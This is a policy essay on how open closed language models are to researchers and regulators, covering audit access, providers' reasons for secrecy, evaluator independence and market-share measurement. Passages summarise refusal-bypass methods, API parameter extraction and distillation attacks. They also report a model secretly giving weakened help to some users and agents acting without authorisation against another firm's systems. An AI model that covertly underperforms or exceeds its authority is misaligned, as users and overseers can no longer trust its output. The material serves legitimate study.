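Michaelov and colleagues make the scientific case in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* The credit assignment problem they describe gets harder when a researcher compares two models. If one performs better, the cause might be its size, its training data, its training method or the instructions it was given. Six of the 13 companies in the Index, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero in the category covering information about the model itself, including its size and architecture.

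No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, or how many of the questions researchers use to test a model were already in its training data. Overlap can make two models look much more alike than they are. Suppose two models answer a public test of 500 questions. Both have memorized the answers to 300 of them, and they disagree on 40 of the remaining 200. The measured disagreement rate is 8 per cent, but it is 20 per cent on the questions that were new to both.

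A researcher can avoid this problem by writing new questions, without seeing the training data. Many comparisons do not require that access either. Outsiders can establish that two closed products behave differently on a given date and with given settings, even if they cannot explain why. The scientific objection is therefore strong against claims about causes but much weaker against descriptions of behaviour, which are all that a rule about disagreement needs.

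In 2024, when outside testing of leading models was fairly new, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors with text-only, or black-box, access may reach misleading conclusions, and that they get little help in explaining or fixing the failures they find. They called for auditors to also have white-box access to the model's parameters, and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

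White-box access helps testers find failures faster. A tester with only a text interface has to try one wording after another to find one that gets past the model's defences. With white-box access, the tester can use the model's parameters to compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, and try the changes most likely to work first. The tester can also train the model further. A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous procedure may still have learned it, and a little extra training can remove the refusal and reveal what it has learned. This is important for a regulator who wants to know what a thief could do with stolen parameters.

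### Which conclusions need the parameters

How useful a model's parameters are to an evaluator depends on whether the conclusion is about typical behaviour or about the worst that the model could do. Suppose an evaluator picks 3,000 job applications at random from those a model screens, and finds that it handled every one correctly. The evaluator can then be 95 per cent confident that the model's error rate is below about one in 1,000. Access to the parameters would add very little to that estimate. Average error rates and rates of disagreement between models are both measures of typical behaviour.

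The same result would be poor evidence that a model never helps anyone build a weapon. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean a thousand failures in a million dangerous requests, and people who want such help keep rewording their requests until one works. The auditors are right that text-only testing is too weak for this purpose. White-box access makes the search for failures more thorough, although it doesn't prove that none remain.

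Questions about a model's ancestry fall in between. Anthropic earned a point from Stanford CRFM for telling it that Claude models are not derived from other frontier models, while OpenAI disclosed nothing about what o3 was derived from. An outsider who notices that two models make the same peculiar mistakes may suspect that one descends from the other, but confirming it would probably take both models' parameters or the developers' records.

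A regulator worried about monoculture may not need to know whether one model is a copy of another or both learned from similar data. If the two models almost never disagree, their users are exposed to the same errors either way. The difference matters more for choosing a remedy, because ordering a company to stop relabelling a rival's model would help only if one is a copy.

Explaining why two unrelated models make the same error is the most demanding task, because it may require access to the training data as well as the parameters. Companies in the Index earned, on average, only 15 per cent of the points for describing the properties of their data.

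For rules based on disagreement, the most useful information is a record of how people use the model. Without it, an evaluator can't draw 3,000 applications at random from the model's real workload and must guess what people ask. Suppose two models disagree on 30 per cent of legal questions and 5 per cent of cooking questions. The overall disagreement rate is 7.5 per cent if a tenth of real questions are legal and the rest are about cooking, but 17.5 per cent if half are legal. An evaluator would need the usage records to know which figure was right. Such records fall under outside-the-box access, the less discussed half of what Casper and colleagues asked for.

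## The providers' case for withholding

AI companies have several good reasons to withhold part of their usage records and model internals. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Anthropic gave similar reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Neither company's examples include the number of requests a model answers.

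### Privacy and business contracts

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and divorces, and removing their names doesn't make the transcripts safe to publish. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Chatbot conversations usually contain more detail than searches. Businesses also put customer files, source code and unreleased plans into their prompts, and some choose a provider partly because its contract limits what it may keep or share.

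Supporting researchers could require a provider to keep more transcripts than it otherwise would. OpenAI, for example, has no transcripts to share from customers with zero data retention. An archive built for research would be a new target for hackers and subpoenas.

User privacy is a strong reason not to publish transcripts. It is a weaker reason to refuse access to researchers who would see only summaries that software prepares inside the provider's systems. It hardly applies to totals, because reporting that a model answered 50 million requests in October, for example, doesn't identify anyone.

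If a provider divides the totals finely, they can reveal what particular customers are doing. If it reports requests by town and subject, and a town with one law firm accounts for 12 questions about bankruptcy, the neighbours may guess who asked them. Rivals of a named insurer could infer from its monthly count that it is automating its claims department. A provider can therefore reasonably refuse to name customers or report on very small groups, but it could still publish a national total for each model.

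### Competition

Usage totals are commercially valuable. If a provider published monthly requests for each of its models, a rival could see which models were losing customers and cut prices on its competing ones. Investors would treat any fall in requests as bad news, which matters to companies that, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings.

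If only one provider discloses its totals, its rivals get all this information and it gets nothing in return. That disadvantage may be why OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all withheld their totals from the Transparency Index, and it suggests that relying on voluntary disclosure won't work. A law requiring every provider to report would remove the disadvantage of going first.

Publication could still do some harm. In a market with few sellers, up-to-date figures on each one's sales can help them keep prices high, because each can quickly see when another has undercut it. But older figures are less useful for this, and they would be enough for a regulator enforcing an annual limit on market share. The regulator could also receive exact figures in confidence and publish rounded ones.

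Providers share some information with each other when it benefits them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect attempts to copy their models. This shows that rivals can pass data through a third party without publishing it, though not that they would share totals, since sales figures are much more sensitive than signs of an attack.

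### Recovering parameters through an API

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that an outsider with ordinary API access could recover some of a closed model's parameters from its outputs. A language model's final step converts an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the scores cannot all vary independently. The patterns among them reveal how long the list is and, with enough data, what the last layer of parameters looks like.

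The researchers recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, apart from an ambiguity that no amount of querying can remove. They also confirmed that the models' internal lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the length of the list, for less than $200, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the layer extraction beforehand, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

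The last layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run a copy of it. But Carlini and colleagues found it surprising that anyone could steal *any* parameters of a commercial model. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

The attack worked on APIs that either returned log-probabilities for every token or offered "logit bias", a setting that lets customers raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens. As Carlini and colleagues describe it, the attack would not work on a service that lacked this setting and returned log-probabilities for only the few likeliest tokens. Researchers could still use such a service to see whether a model strongly favored one answer or was almost evenly split. The result therefore supports restricting certain features more than it supports removing log-probabilities altogether.

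### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, is a larger commercial threat. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller ones, but a rival can also distill them without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, and said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns.

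Anthropic objects to distillation partly on safety grounds, because a copy can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's filters. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), for example, the company accuses Zhipu, another Chinese developer, of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in saying this, but the argument would hold without it.

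Copiers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's tests of models trained on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8. A copy trained with the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained with only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. Copiers evidently gain less from summaries, but it is hard to say how much less without knowing what the copies scored before this training.

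Log-probabilities also help copiers, because a copy can learn more from each answer if its training data show which other tokens the original model was likely to produce.

By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped showing customers their models' full reasoning. OpenAI's and Google's newest models mostly don't return log-probabilities either, and Anthropic's API didn't offer them even in 2025. A researcher comparing leading closed models at the end of 2026 will therefore usually have to work from the final answers alone.

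Some of Anthropic's newer defences also restrict ordinary customers. API accounts opened after August 31, 2026 cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, because distillers had used such edits to extract hidden reasoning. Researchers also edit conversations, for instance to test whether changing one earlier remark changes the final answer. Anthropic also blocks requests that appear to be fishing for reasoning, and has charged for these blocked requests since September 24. It says the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent. According to the company's early evidence, its new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

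A test of how often models disagree can look like distillation. Anthropic says the warning signs are massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training. A researcher who sends a model 500 job applications 20 times each makes 10,000 nearly identical requests. But MiniMax's campaign was about 1,300 times larger, and the researcher needs only one-word recommendations, which have little value as training data.

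The threat of distillation justifies checking who is sending such requests, but not refusing the test. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programs, which distillers had exploited. The threat is irrelevant to usage figures, since nobody can train a model on them.

### Theft and misuse

Anyone who stole a model's parameters could run it without the provider's filters. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are two configurations of one model, Anthropic concluded that a determined attempt by a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unfiltered biological capabilities, for example by stealing the parameters. Anthropic didn't think that such states were prioritizing this. Few companies would volunteer such an assessment of their own security, so it is evidence that Anthropic's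 caution about parameters is sincere.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models see this loss of control as a strength, because no single company can decide who uses the models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspect regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition.

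That dispute is about giving everyone a copy of the model's parameters. An evaluator who works with the parameters on the provider's own servers never receives a copy, so the danger is much smaller, although each additional person with access adds to it.

Fear of misuse is also a reason to keep some details of the safeguards secret. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals used Claude. Knowing exactly which requests the filters miss would help these groups, but usage statistics, such as the number of users in Brazil, would not.

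### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with a restriction it tried to hide from the people it affected. Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would give deliberately weakened help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users would see no notice of this, unlike those whose questions about biology or cybersecurity went to a less capable model.

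Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* preserves part of the original wording, which listed methods such as modifying the user's prompt and altering how the model processed it. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organizations.

Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. Secrecy presumably had a purpose too, since a user might reword a request after seeing a refusal but accept a mediocre answer.

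Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden limits "appalling" and anti-science. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also reports a worry that the restrictions would prevent academic research.

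Anthropic backed down the day after the release. A spokesperson apologized and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company kept the restriction but made it visible, and it now treats flagged requests the same way as requests about biology and cybersecurity.

Making the limits visible helped anyone measuring the models. Suppose a researcher puts 200 questions about AI training to Fable and a rival model, and the safeguards secretly weaken 60 of Fable's answers. The researcher would blame the model for a difference caused by the company's policy. With visible limits, the researcher can exclude those 60 questions, or count them separately as part of what users receive. Hidden limits would matter much less in a test on ordinary subjects, where a rate of 0.03 per cent means three answers in 10,000. Anthropic's safety argument supports refusing certain requests, but disguising the refusals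 requires a further argument, which the company abandoned almost immediately.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

In October the argument turned to evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic's Amodei had said in September that these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Then Reuters, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

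Anthropic replied that the report didn't describe all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

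Secondary accounts differ on the contracts that Reuters saw. Stan describes one that let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes contracts that forbade it.

OpenAI's flagged cuts are easier to defend than Anthropic's right to approve reports by new firms. Readers can see that something is missing when a cut is flagged, while Anthropic could use its right of approval to block a whole report. New evaluators may be more likely to reveal a secret by accident, but they are less able to resist pressure from a company whose business they want to keep.

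Two published reviews suggest that evaluators can work under such conditions and still criticize the companies they review. The nonprofit METR saw non-public material from Anthropic, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. In August, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorized actions against another company's systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone after the company commented. The investigators said they had marked every omission relevant to their conclusions.

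Trade secrets are a better reason for redacting a report than for controlling its conclusions. A finding that two products answered 8 per cent of questions differently, for example, reveals little about how either company trained its model. Even redaction can go too far. A person with experience of past reviews told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk.

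One precaution under discussion would bar evaluators working inside one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but it would also make companies harder to compare. A team studying real conversations at both Anthropic and OpenAI would have to visit them in turn, and one of the models might change between visits. Separate teams could instead send their results to a central body, provided they had agreed on questions and definitions beforehand.

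Companies also have some choice over who tests their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The following month, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Outsiders can learn a great deal from such access, but only if the company chooses to grant it.

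### The cost of supporting researchers

Giving outside investigators deep access takes staff time as well as trust. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs. Company staff have to prepare such records, explain them and check the resulting report for secrets. If a hundred university groups asked for the same access, even a large provider would have to turn most of them away.

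Evaluators also need funding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside, though Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Pooled funding would weaken the evaluator's incentive to please any one company.

Usage totals should take far less effort to produce. Providers already count API requests for billing and many chat messages to enforce usage limits. The main work would be agreeing on what to count. An AI agent that calls a model 200 times to book one holiday could count as one task or 200 requests, and if two providers chose differently, their figures would not be comparable.

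### What each reason justifies

Cost can limit how many researchers a provider supports in any of these ways. The other reasons apply more selectively.

| Information or access | Reasons that survive | What a provider could still offer |
|---|---|---|
| Total use of each model | Competition, for recent and exact figures | Older or rounded figures to the public, exact ones to a regulator |
| Use by country, task or customer | Privacy for small groups, contracts for named customers, and competition | Figures for broad categories |
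| Transcripts | Privacy and contracts; also distillation, since a large archive would be free training data | Summaries that reveal no individual conversation |
| Answers through the API | Distillation at very large scale, and misuse on dangerous subjects | Tests with thousands of ordinary questions, and visible refusals |
| Log-probabilities | Parameter extraction and distillation | Values for the few likeliest tokens, in limited quantities, to vetted researchers |
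| Reasoning text | Distillation | Summaries, or supervised reading on the provider's premises |
| Parameters | Theft, misuse and trade secrets | Supervised work on the provider's own servers |
| Evaluators' reports | Trade secrets and details that would help attackers | Publication with every significant cut marked |

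## Whether deployment shares can be estimated without the providers

Outsiders can estimate some deployment shares without the providers' help, but rarely the ones needed to apply a rule. They can tell that more people use ChatGPT than Claude, and that businesses buying through certain gateways spend most of their money on closed models. But they can't tell whether any one closed model handles more than half of all requests, because most requests go straight to the providers.

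### Users, tokens, money and decisions

A provider's rank depends on the unit of measurement. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes tens of trillions of tokens a month from its customers' applications to AI providers. The table shows some of the gateway's figures for June 2026, from *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

| Provider | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
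|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32% | 61% |
| Google | 24% | At most about 18% |
| DeepSeek | 22.6% | Under 4% |
| OpenAI | 10.3% | 16.1% |

(Vercel doesn't give Google's share of spending. The top four American labs together took 95 per cent, which leaves about 18 per cent after Anthropic and OpenAI.)

DeepSeek handled more than twice as many tokens as OpenAI but received less than a quarter as much money. A rule that capped every provider at half the market would restrict Anthropic if market share were measured by spending, but no provider if it were measured by tokens.

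Counting users gives a third ranking. Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) puts regular users at 900 million for ChatGPT and more than 750 million for Google's Gemini. Claude is far behind. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, says Claude has a solid base of business users but is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". The comparison with Vercel isn't quite fair, since Vercel's customers are application developers and most ChatGPT users are not. But if a regulator wrote "half the market" into a rule without specifying a unit, the rule could be read in any of these ways.

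Counting business contracts would give yet another measure of share. According to Sacra, a research firm that summarized Anthropic's securities filing, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. They made up about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's customers and 74 per cent of its revenue. A rival could easily have more customers than Anthropic but much less revenue.

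No one publishes a count of the decisions each model affects, although that is what a regulator of hiring or lending would most want to know. Token counts are a poor substitute. If a lender's software uses 1,500 tokens to reject a loan application and a programming agent uses 3 million to fix a bug, the bug fix counts 2,000 times as much as the loan decision. To convert tokens into decisions, a researcher would have to know what each business does with the model's answers, which often even the provider doesn't know.

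How the market is defined matters as much as the unit of measurement. On Vercel's gateway, Google's models handled 54 per cent of the tokens for education and less than 2 per cent of those for coding agents. Google would therefore exceed a 50 per cent limit in education but fall far below it in coding.

### What gateways show

OpenRouter, another gateway, gives developers a single interface to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the gateway. The team, from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, did not see the prompts or answers. Each record includes the time, the model, the provider and the number of tokens, which is enough to calculate each model's share of tokens.

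To find out what people used the models for, OpenRouter ran classification software on a random sample of about 0.25 per cent of prompts, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. It included only customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. Customers with confidential work were presumably less likely to agree, so the breakdown by task may be less reliable than the token counts.

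Three teams have used OpenRouter data to estimate the share of use that goes to open-weight models, and their estimates differ. Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third of tokens by late 2025. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that it stayed below 30 per cent and had declined since August. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found an average of 20 per cent.

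The two estimates differ partly because they cover different periods, and the share grew during 2025. But estimates of a third in late 2025 and less than 30 per cent throughout can't both be right unless the teams classified models differently or worked from different data. Demirer and colleagues scraped OpenRouter's public pages and recovered older versions from the Internet Archive, while Aubakirova and colleagues had the company's own records. A disagreement of a few percentage points about a single platform is tolerable for describing a trend, but it could decide whether a market passes a legal test.

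A larger problem is that OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform a "representative lens" on AI use because of its global scale and diversity, but a large sample can still be biased. OpenRouter charges customers 5.5 per cent when they buy credits, according to Demirer and colleagues. A company that has settled on Claude can avoid that fee by buying from Anthropic, so OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately those who want to try several models or switch between them.

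Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, checked many of their findings against data on businesses that buy AI through Microsoft's Azure cloud. This check is useful because companies often choose a cloud for reasons unrelated to AI. But during the period studied, Azure sold OpenAI's models and not yet Anthropic's, so its data can't show how large companies divide their use between the two.

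The same paper shows why counting customers can mislead. In a given month, more than half of firms used only one model, and most of the others concentrated over 90 per cent of their use on one. Counting a firm as a customer of every model it tries therefore makes the less popular models look far more heavily used than they are.

Vercel values all traffic at list prices, ignoring the discounts that large customers negotiate. For its shares of tokens and spending, it counts as open-weight only the traffic of four labs that serve their own models, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. This excludes open models that other companies host, such as Alibaba's Qwen, so the true open-weight shares are higher than the 29 per cent of tokens and 4 per cent of spending that Vercel reports.

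### How fast shares change

Even a perfect measurement would soon be out of date. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten models that led in December had 20 per cent of the market four months earlier and did not exist ten months earlier. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models rose from 11 per cent of tokens in April 2026 to 29 per cent in June. In four days, Claude Fable 5 reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Then an American export-control directive took effect, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for the rest of the month.

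A rule could deal with this by averaging over a year. Providers that replace their own models are a harder problem. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mostly took use from older Sonnets rather than from rivals. Suppose a model has 60 per cent of a market and its provider releases a successor that takes half of its users. Each version now has 30 per cent, so neither exceeds a limit of 50 per cent. If the two make nearly the same mistakes, the market is hardly any safer than before. Limiting each provider's share instead would prevent this, but it would treat a provider's models as one even when they behave very differently.

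### Surveys and web traffic

A survey avoids the gateways' main bias because the researcher chooses whom to ask. Epoch AI's questionnaire, *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, asks people which of eleven named services they used in the past seven days and how many messages they sent. The answers could be used to estimate each service's share of users and, more roughly, its share of messages, since few people remember how many messages they sent last week.

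Shares by users need careful definition because many people use several services. If 60 of 100 surveyed chatbot users say they use ChatGPT, 40 say Gemini and 20 say Claude, ChatGPT reaches 60 per cent of users but accounts for half of the 120 answers. It would exceed a 55 per cent limit only under the first definition.

Survey estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, published by the San Francisco Fed, compares surveys taken at about the same time. About 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. A survey of senior managers implied that 54 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that used language models, and 78 per cent at firms that had adopted AI of any kind. The last two figures include workers who never use AI themselves but work at firms where someone else does.

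Surveys can also help show how unusual a platform's users are. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) reports that the most common 5 per cent of tasks accounted for 19 per cent of generative AI use in a survey of American workers, but 57 per cent in data from chat platforms. The chat data alone would make AI use at work seem much more concentrated in a few tasks than workers report.

Web traffic is another source that doesn't depend on the AI companies. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an article on the OECD's AI site, describes a monthly count of unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites from February 2024 to March 2026. Visitors to smaller chatbots almost always visit one of these three too, so the count covers nearly everyone who uses a chatbot on the web in the countries studied. *Measuring AI Diffusion* uses signals from Microsoft's software to estimate the share of working-age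 people who use AI in 148 economies. This could help estimate the total number of users, but it isn't broken down by provider.

None of these methods captures the use of models inside other companies' products, which is what most worries critics of monoculture. Applicants rejected by hiring software can't tell a pollster which model read their application, and often don't know that one did. The exchange between the employer's software and the provider doesn't appear in web traffic.

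### What the companies' own figures leave out

The best-known company user counts can't be compared directly. As Neodata Group's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) points out, ChatGPT's 900 million users are weekly and Gemini's 750 million are monthly. Gemini's average number of weekly users could be anywhere from about 188 million, if each person used it in only one week of a four-week month, to 750 million, if everyone used it every week. ChatGPT therefore had between 1.2 and 4.8 times as many weekly users as Gemini, assuming both figures describe the same month.

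User totals also leave out people who reach a model through another company's app.

Companies' usage reports are more detailed but narrower. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's first large study, covered the consumer product, which about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted by July 2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. A separate page covers organizations.

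Anthropic's Economic Index reports cover both consumers and businesses, using samples from the Claude.ai app and Anthropic's own API. The samples leave out customers who buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these may well include many large, cautious companies. Results also vary by product. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found, for example, that people get more explanations from its chat product than from Claude Code, its programming tool.

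*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares several of these reports and cautions that they differ in populations, products, time windows and categories. It cites Anthropic's finding that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, a larger share than in consumer ChatGPT. Claude's users may be more technical, but the reports can't show by how much, because the ChatGPT figures exclude programmers who use OpenAI's models through Codex. Even if the reports matched perfectly, calculating market shares would still require each company's total usage.

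Securities filings contain totals in dollars, and a company that misstates them can face legal penalties. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and in November it added its third-quarter results. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion that quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

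Revenue doesn't directly measure use, though. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent rather than 47, so the reported growth understates the growth in use. Free users add nothing to revenue, however many messages they send. According to Sacra, about a fifth of third-quarter revenue came from five customers. If some of them build Claude into products they sell, a single customer may represent millions of users.

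Accounting choices can also distort comparisons between companies. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) notes that Anthropic records sales through cloud marketplaces gross. If a customer pays a cloud host $100 for Claude and the host keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. A company that reports net would record $80. If these were the only two companies in the market and they had identical sales through such hosts, the first would appear to have 56 per cent of the market and the second 44 per cent. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned of this distortion before the filing became public. Gross figures are better for measuring what customers spend, but a regulator would need them from every company.

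### How far a sample of 1 per cent can go

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter carried just under 1 per cent of the market for inference, which means running trained models for customers. Closed models took over 95 per cent of the spending on the platform. If OpenRouter handled 1 per cent of all inference spending and closed models took 96 per cent of that, their share of the whole market could be anywhere from 0.96 to 99.96 per cent, unless we assume something about the spending outside OpenRouter.

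Let s be the fraction of all spending that researchers can observe, c the closed models' share of it, and u their share of the spending that nobody has observed. Closed models' share of all spending is then

S = s × c + (1 − s) × u

Here s is 0.01 and c is 0.96. If none of the unobserved spending goes to closed models, S is 0.96 per cent. If all of it does, S is 99.96 per cent. So without an assumption about the other 99 per cent of the market, the data rule out almost no value of S.

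The range is always 1 − s wide. Analysing another 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter would make c more precise, but it would narrow the range only if OpenRouter's share of the market had grown.

That share may be smaller than Nagle and Yue say. They calculate that OpenRouter's customers could have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025 by switching from closed models to cheaper open ones that did better on benchmarks. They put this at 57 to 80 per cent of the platform's revenue, which implies revenue of about $182 million. The lowest of their three estimates of the whole market is $35.1 billion. OpenRouter's share of that is about 0.5 per cent, and the range for S becomes 0.48 to 99.98 per cent.

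Anyone who wants a more useful answer has to assume something about the spending that OpenRouter doesn't carry.

| Assumption about spending outside OpenRouter | Closed share of all spending | How to check the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96–99.96% | Nothing to check |
| At least half goes to closed models | 50.5–99.96% | Add up the revenue of companies that sell only closed models |
| The closed share is within ten points of OpenRouter's | 86.1–99.96% | Compare OpenRouter with several other gateways and clouds |
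| The closed share is at least as high as OpenRouter's | 96–99.96% | Compare the bills of firms that use gateways with those of firms that don't |
| The closed share is the same as OpenRouter's | 96% | Collect AI bills from a random sample of firms |

There is a good argument for the assumption in the fourth row, because customers who buy directly from Anthropic are buying closed models and don't appear in OpenRouter's records. But customers who buy directly from companies that host open models, such as Together AI and Groq, don't appear there either, so the assumption still needs checking. Vercel found that open-weight labs took just under 4 per cent of spending in June 2026, which is close to OpenRouter's figure. This is encouraging, but if the two gateways attract similar customers, both figures could be wrong in the same direction.

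Securities filings make the second row much easier to check. All of Anthropic's revenue counts as closed-model revenue. If customers spent a hypothetical $40 billion on AI models in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's $17 billion alone would make the closed share at least 42.5 per cent. That total would have to include chatbot subscriptions, which contribute to Anthropic's revenue but which Nagle and Yue leave out.

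A rule about a single provider would depend on a similar calculation. Anthropic received more than half of all spending in that quarter only if the total was below $34 billion. Vercel's figure of 61 per cent covers only one gateway, so it can't show whether this was the case, but revenue figures from a few large rivals could. If those rivals together earned more than $17 billion, Anthropic's share was below half, whatever the smaller companies earned.

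The small sample also weakens Nagle and Yue's best-known result. They estimate that customers across the whole market could save $24.8 billion a year by switching to better open models, with a range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. That range accounts for uncertainty about the size of the market and about which models to compare, but not for the possibility that customers elsewhere choose differently from OpenRouter's. Without assumptions about those customers, the data show savings of only about $0.1 billion.

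Spending may be the wrong quantity to bound anyway. Closed models accounted for over 95 per cent of OpenRouter's revenue but 80 per cent of its tokens, because open models are much cheaper. A hospital that runs a downloaded open model on its own computers pays no provider for inference, and its use appears in nobody's records. Nagle and Yue say this local use is nearly impossible to measure completely. Even complete totals from the providers of closed models would leave it out, so they would give only an upper limit on each provider's share of all use.

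### Conversations that users donate or share

Researchers outside the companies study what people ask AI models mostly through conversations that users have donated or posted. The AI Observatory, a project that MIT Technology Review reported on in August 2026, combines seven such collections. It has 85,633 exchanges from 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models, dating from 2023 to 2025. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Anka Reuel of Stanford, one of the project's leaders, says that companies' usage reports have "no independent source to corroborate" them.

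The Observatory's researchers labelled the conversations using 145 features covering areas such as topic, interaction style and sensitive content. They publish the labels but don't redistribute the conversations. Because they used the same features for every provider's models, they could make comparisons that separate company reports don't allow. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models drew more coding, Gemini more roleplay and social interaction, ChatGPT more homework help, and Grok more news and politics.

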